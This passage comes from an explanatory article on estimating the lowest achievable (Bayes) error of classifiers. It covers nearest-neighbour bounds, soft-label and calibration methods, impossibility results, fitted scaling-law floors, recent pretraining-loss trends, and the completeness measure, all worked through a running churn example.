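Declining to predict for the 50 coin-flip customers lowers the expected error rate from 6.3% to 4.0%, because 38 misses remain among 950 customers. The customers are no easier to predict than before, and the company still has to decide what to do about those 50. But abstention uses only the inputs, so the lower error rate also holds for new customers from the same population, unlike the lower rate you get by deleting known errors from a test set.

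The company doesn't know η, so it must apply the rule to a model's estimated probabilities, and it will decline too few cases if the model is overconfident. The rule also can't separate the 30 persistent errors from the rest of the 90 similar customers. If the models give all 90 a 1/3 chance of leaving and d is 0.3, the company must decline to classify all of them, including the 60 whom the models would have classified correctly.

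## Estimating the lowest achievable error

A company can't find η for each customer, but to compare its best model with the Bayes error it needs only the average of min(η, 1 − η) over all customers. Any model's held-out error rate is an upper limit on the Bayes error, apart from chance in the test sample. If a model misclassifies 110 of 1,000 customers, the Bayes error is probably at most about 13%. It is much harder to show that the Bayes error is close to the model's error rate.

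### Bounds from the nearest neighbour

One of the oldest methods uses the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training sample. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that with unlimited data its error rate is at most twice the Bayes error. The neighbour then has practically the same input as the new case, so the prediction is wrong with probability 2η(1 − η), the chance that two labels for one input differ. For two classes, averaging over all inputs gives

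Bayes error ≤ nearest-neighbour error ≤ 2 × Bayes error × (1 − Bayes error)

and solving the second inequality gives a lower limit:

Bayes error ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2 × nearest-neighbour error))/2

In the running example, the nearest-neighbour error with unlimited data would be 8.9%. The Bayes error must then lie between 4.7% and 8.9%, and the true value is 6.3%.

With real data, the nearest customer may be quite different and have another η. This usually raises the classifier's error rate, so the lower limit can exceed the true Bayes error. Parity labels are an extreme case, where the formula can give a lower limit near 50% even though the Bayes error is zero.

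### Averaging soft labels

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed a more direct method for two classes. If somebody can supply η for each of n samples, the estimate is

estimated Bayes error = (1/n) × Σ min(ηᵢ, 1 − ηᵢ)

The method doesn't need a model or the inputs, so it works equally well for large images and confidential patient records. If the values of η are exact, the estimate is correct on average. At least 95% of the time, it is within 2.1 percentage points of the true value with 1,000 samples and within 0.7 points with 10,000.

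A variant uses probabilities for only one of the classes. Suppose a hospital has kept records only of patients who turned out to have a disease, each with an accurate probability r of disease. If π is the share of all patients who have the disease, then

Bayes error = π × (1 − average of max(0, 2 − 1/r))

Exact class probabilities are rarely available. One substitute is a classifier's own predicted probabilities. When Ishida and colleagues tried this on artificial data with a known Bayes error, the estimates were usually too low because the network was overconfident. The other substitute is the share of annotators who chose each class, which is also biased.

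Take a coin-flip sample and ask two annotators. Half the time they agree, and the formula gives 0. The other half they differ, and it gives 0.5. The average is 0.25, although the true value is 0.5. With a single label per sample, the formula always gives 0. This table shows the average estimate for the 1,000 samples of the running example:

| Votes per sample | Average estimate for a coin-flip sample | Average estimate for all 1,000 samples |
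| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 5.7% |
| 50 | 0.44 | 6.0% |
| Exact η | 0.50 | 6.3% |

Ushio and colleagues prove that this bias is never upward and that its size depends on how close η is to 0.5. Away from 0.5, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as the number of votes grows. At exactly 0.5, halving it takes four times as many votes. For separating animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes per image, they calculate that the shortfall is at most 0.28 percentage points. An earlier bound was 56 points. The new bound assumes that the Bayes error is at most 0.05%, which is a strong model's error rate on the original CIFAR-10 labels. The lowest error rate on the annotators' votes is probably higher, so the bound should probably be somewhat above 0.28 points.

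Ishida and colleagues correct the bias by using a sign label for each sample, which records whether η is above or below 0.5. If u is the share of votes for class 1, the corrected formula averages 1 − u over the samples where class 1 is more likely, and u over the others. For a coin-flip sample with two votes, u is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average is now 0.5, the correct value.

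The correction works even with one vote per sample, but it needs the sign labels, which are exactly the Bayes classifier's answers. Anyone who had them would already have solved the classification problem. With one vote, the corrected formula only counts how often the recorded label differs from those answers.

If we guess the sign labels from some of the votes, we get an upper limit instead. With ten votes per sample, for example, we use five to choose the more likely class and count how often the other five disagree with it. We sometimes choose the wrong class, so the result is too high on average. In the running example, where the true value is 6.3%, this estimate averages 6.8%, while the ordinary formula with all ten votes averages 5.7%.

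### When the annotators see less than they should

More votes don't help if the annotators' judgements differ systematically from the process that produced the labels. Ishida and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in four different ways and estimated the Bayes error for each from the CIFAR-10H votes. A vision transformer had an error rate below the estimate in all four cases, which should be impossible.

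The first suspicion was that the model had benefited from near-copies of test images in its training data, or that researchers had tuned their models to this test set. The model's error rate rose on a version of the test set without the copies, and rose further on a newly collected test set, but it stayed below the estimated lowest achievable error.

The way the labels were produced better explains this. The original researchers found the images by searching the internet for a class name, shrank them to 32 pixels across, and had people remove the mistakes. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken image and had to choose among ten classes. They therefore disagreed more than the uncertainty in the original labels justified, which made the estimate too high. When Ishida and colleagues scored the transformer against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes, its error rate matched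 or slightly exceeded the estimate. The estimate was a reasonable lower limit on the error in predicting the votes, but not in predicting the original labels.

Suppose the running example consists of photographs, and the annotators see only small copies. Their votes now split 80–20 on 100 of the 800 clearest photographs, although the recorded labels are still 99% predictable. With unlimited votes, the estimate is 7 + 20 + 30 + 25 = 82 misses, or 8.2%, so a model with a 7% error rate would seem to beat the Bayes error. With only two votes per photograph, the estimate averages 5.9%, which is close to the true Bayes error of 6.3% only because the two biases nearly cancel.

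### Correcting the votes with recorded labels

Ushio and colleagues correct distorted soft labels by calibration. They need one recorded label per sample from the process whose Bayes error they want to estimate. They recommend isotonic calibration, which sorts the samples by their soft labels and finds the sequence of probabilities that never decreases and fits the recorded labels most closely in squared error. Here is a small example:

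| Share of votes for "dog" | Recorded label (1 = dog) | Calibrated probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The labels of the third and fourth samples are in the wrong order, so both samples get the average of the two labels. The estimated Bayes error falls from 25% with the raw votes to about 17%. Six samples are far too few for a real estimate, partly because calibration can fit chance patterns in such a small set.

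Applied to many photographs like those above, the method would correct the 8.2% estimate. The 100 clear photographs and the 150 with η = 0.8 all have an 80–20 split, so calibration gives them the same probability, 0.876, which is the share of these 250 photographs that have their more likely label. They then contribute 31 expected misses, and the estimate becomes 7 + 31 + 25 = 63, or 6.3%.

This works because all 250 photographs are on the same side of 0.5. If the votes mix photographs from both sides, the estimate stays too high. Ushio and colleagues give an extreme example, in which two classes are equally common and the inputs separate them perfectly. A soft label of 0.5 for every sample is perfectly calibrated, since half the samples belong to each class, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true one is zero. The error can also be overestimated for the 90 similar customers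 from the previous section, whose calibrated probability of 1/3 gives 30 expected misses even if every customer is predictable.

Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate from isotonic calibration approaches the true value as the dataset grows, assuming that the soft labels put the samples in the right order. Annotators may be too cautious or lean towards one class, but a sample with a higher η must have a higher soft label. Even then, halving the bound on the estimate's error can take eight times as many samples. If the soft labels are also noisy, as vote shares are, the bound includes an additional error that more samples don't remove.

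The true Bayes error of a real dataset is unknown, so we cannot check an estimate directly. But we can add a known amount of label noise and see whether the estimate rises by the expected amount. If we flip a share ρ of the labels at random, the Bayes error rises from β to β + ρ(1 − 2β). For the running example, flipping 10% raises it from 6.3% to 15.0%. In such tests on six datasets, isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, were among the best methods on most datasets. Sorting the soft labels into bins worked well only with a suitable number of bins. The test is less able to detect an estimate that starts at the wrong level. For example, if we used a mediocre model's 11% error rate as the estimate, it would rise by 7.8 points, close to the correct 8.7.

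Ishida and colleagues collected several votes on each test image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and grouped the classes into tops and dresses versus everything else. They estimated the Bayes error at 3.48%, and a ResNet-18 tested on randomly drawn votes had an error rate of 3.85%.

The other estimate concerns decisions to accept or reject papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It uses calibrated reviewer scores and puts the Bayes error between 6.8% (for 2017) and 9.6% (for 2022). This assumes that a paper's average score determines its probability of acceptance and that the rest is chance. The organisers also read the reviews and discussions, so a predictor that used those might have a lower error. The estimate measures only how predictable the decisions are, not how good they are.

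### What no method can guarantee

All these estimates depend on assumptions about how the labels arise. In *Are all models wrong?*, Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) prove that, for a large enough model class, no useful method can avoid such assumptions if it has only one label per sample. They consider methods that take n samples and return a lower limit on the error of the best model in the class. A valid method must be right with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution of the data. Always returning zero is valid but useless, as is ignoring the data and returning a positive number with probability α and zero otherwise.

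Their main result concerns classes that can fit N samples perfectly, where N is much larger than n². The argument goes as follows:

1. Draw N cases from the real population and imagine that these are the whole population.
2. Draw n samples from the N cases, putting each back before drawing the next. The chance of drawing any case twice is at most n²/(2N), so the result nearly always looks like n samples from the real population.
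3. In the imagined population, some model in the class gets every case right. The lowest achievable error is zero, so a valid method may return a positive limit with probability at most α.
4. The method can't tell which population its samples came from, so it can rarely return a positive limit for the real one either.

probability of a positive lower limit ≤ α + n²/(2N)

With 1,000 samples, α = 5% and a class that can fit 10 million samples, a valid method returns a positive limit at most 10% of the time. The construction in the first section fits that many distinct inputs with a two-layer network of slightly more than 20 million weights. The Bayes error is the lowest error over all possible classifiers, and this class can fit any number of samples as long as no input repeats. For photographs, a method that makes no assumptions can therefore do no better than returning a positive number at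 random 5% of the time.

The result does not apply to small classes of models. If no model in the class can fit the training data perfectly, α times the lowest possible training error is a valid lower limit. If the best model misclassifies 8% of the training data and α = 5%, this limit is 0.4%. Müller and colleagues also prove a much tighter limit, which is close to the training error when the sample is large.

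For classes that can fit more than n samples but not many more than n², whether a useful limit is possible depends on the class. There is none for linear functions that predict a number once the class can fit far more than n samples, but there is one for functions that take at most m different values, for m up to about n². To see why, suppose 1,000 outcomes are all different, and m is 100,000. If the outcomes could take only 100,000 values, we would expect at least about five matching pairs among the 1,000, just as shared birthdays are common in a large group. Finding none is good evidence that every function in the class makes errors.

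Some estimators approach the Bayes error for every distribution as the dataset grows, but there is no general guarantee of how fast. András Antos, Luc Devroye and László Györfi proved in 1999 that for any estimator and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a distribution on which the estimator's average error keeps exceeding what that rate would allow. This holds even if the inputs are whole numbers. Without further assumptions, nobody can say how many samples are enough for an estimate within one percentage point.

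Both results are about datasets with one label per sample. Two independent labels per input give a lower limit on the Bayes error without any assumption about how η varies, because η(1 − η) is never larger than min(η, 1 − η). The two-vote estimate, which is half the share of pairs that differ, is therefore at or below the Bayes error on average. If 89 of 1,000 pairs differ, the estimate is about 4.4%, and the Bayes error is at least about 3.7% with 95% confidence. The second label has to come from the same process as the first, so this method doesn't work for customer churn, where each customer's outcome is observed only once.

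The other methods avoid the impossibility results by assuming something about the data:

| Method | What has to be true | Likely error if it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour bounds | Similar inputs have similar η, and the dataset is large enough to contain close neighbours | Too high |
| Average over vote shares | There are many votes, from the same process as the recorded labels | Too low with few votes, too high if annotators see less |
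| Calibrated soft labels | A higher soft label always means a higher η | Too high |
| A model's own probabilities | The model's probabilities equal η | Too low if the model is overconfident, too high if it misses information |

### Floors read off a curve

Another common method is to train on increasing amounts of data, or with increasingly large models, and estimate where the error will level off. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, reviews the evidence that a language model's loss falls predictably with model size, data and computing, roughly as a power law. A pure power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and it falls towards zero. To allow for a floor, researchers add a constant F:

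error = F + a × n^(−b)

Here n is the amount of data (or the model size), and a and b are also fitted. The constant mainly affects the curve at large n, where each measurement takes the most computing and there are usually few measurements.

An estimate of F from only three measurements can be very uncertain. Suppose the error rate is 11.0% with 1,000 training records, 10.0% with 2,000 and 9.2% with 4,000. Under this formula, each doubling reduces the error by a fixed fraction of the previous reduction. Here the drops are 1.0 and 0.8 points, so the fraction is 0.8, the remaining drops add up to 3.2 points and F is 6.0%. If the last measurement had been 9.15%, F would be 4.3%, and if it had been 9.25%, F would be 7.0%. With a test set of 10,000 samples, an error rate near 9% has a standard error of about 0.3 points, six times the 0.05-point change in these examples. Measuring at more training-set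 sizes and using the same test samples for each helps, but the estimate still depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

Even a precise value of F describes only one kind of model trained in one way. In the first section's example, the best model in the chosen class would misclassify 80 of the 1,000 samples. With unlimited data, the error of a model trained from that class would therefore level off at 8.0% or slightly higher, above the Bayes error of 6.3%. F is best treated as a fitted constant for predicting the results of similar models within or slightly beyond the measured range.

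### A loss curve that stopped being flat

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models is a real example of a curve that looked nearly flat for years and then fell steeply. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct next token. Its floor is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain for a perfect predictor. In the running example, the floor is 0.155, which is the average loss when we score the true η in the same way.

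*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, covers 13 models tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the drop from nine months of the new trend would have taken more than five years.

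In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Within a year, it was clear that this plateau was not the limit of what pretraining could achieve.

It is less clear that a scaling law failed, because a scaling law relates loss to computation, data or model size, and OpenAI plotted loss against dates. If computation grows by the same factor every year and the methods stay the same, then under a power law, loss falls by less each year. The steeper fall therefore implies that computation grew faster, the methods improved, or both. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation, which would help to distinguish these explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that both happened, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining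 for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

Measurement problems could also contribute. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, which he doubts but does not rule out, and notes that the held-out sample is small. Tokenization also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the comparison between them, but that change came too early to explain a drop in 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's curve, and its loss also falls over time.

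Models could keep improving at tasks even when their pretraining loss was flat. That loss doesn't include the effects of later reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan explains, teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to this later training and the move to reasoning models. A floor fitted to pretraining loss is therefore a poor guide to the lowest achievable error rate on a classification task.

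### How much of the possible improvement a model has made

An error rate of 11% could be excellent on one task and poor on another. Completeness puts it on a common scale. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the measure for theories of human behaviour, but it works for any predictor:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

Completeness is 0 for a model no better than the baseline and 1 for a model that reaches the lowest achievable error. Suppose 300 of 1,000 customers leave, so a baseline that predicts "stays" for everyone makes 300 errors. If the lowest achievable number of errors is 63, the other 237 are avoidable. A model that makes 110 errors has removed 190 of those 237, so its completeness is about 80%.

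Completeness depends on the estimated floor. The same model's completeness would be 74% with the 4.4% floor from two votes per sample, and 87% with the 8.2% floor from annotators who saw small pictures. A completeness above 100% usually means the estimated floor is too high, although a small excess can come from chance in the test sample. For example, a model that missed 70 customers would reach 106% with the 8.2% floor. The vision transformer's completeness on the original CIFAR-10 labels would also exceed 100%.

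The choice of baseline matters just as much. Against random guessing, which misses 500, the model that misses 110 would have a completeness of 89%. In the Dutch births study, the best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76, and the simulated ceiling was between 0.86 and 0.94. Measured from a baseline of zero, the model achieved 81–88% of the possible improvement. But a model that used only the question about intentions scored 0.64, and measured from that baseline, the best model achieved only 40–55% of the possible improvement.

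A model can also have high completeness when a sizeable share of its errors are avoidable. On Fashion-MNIST, where guessing would be wrong half the time, the ResNet-18 had a completeness of about 99%. Its error rate was 0.37 percentage points above the estimated floor, which implies that about a tenth of its errors were avoidable. For the model that misses 110 customers, the net avoidable share is 47 out of 110, or 43%.
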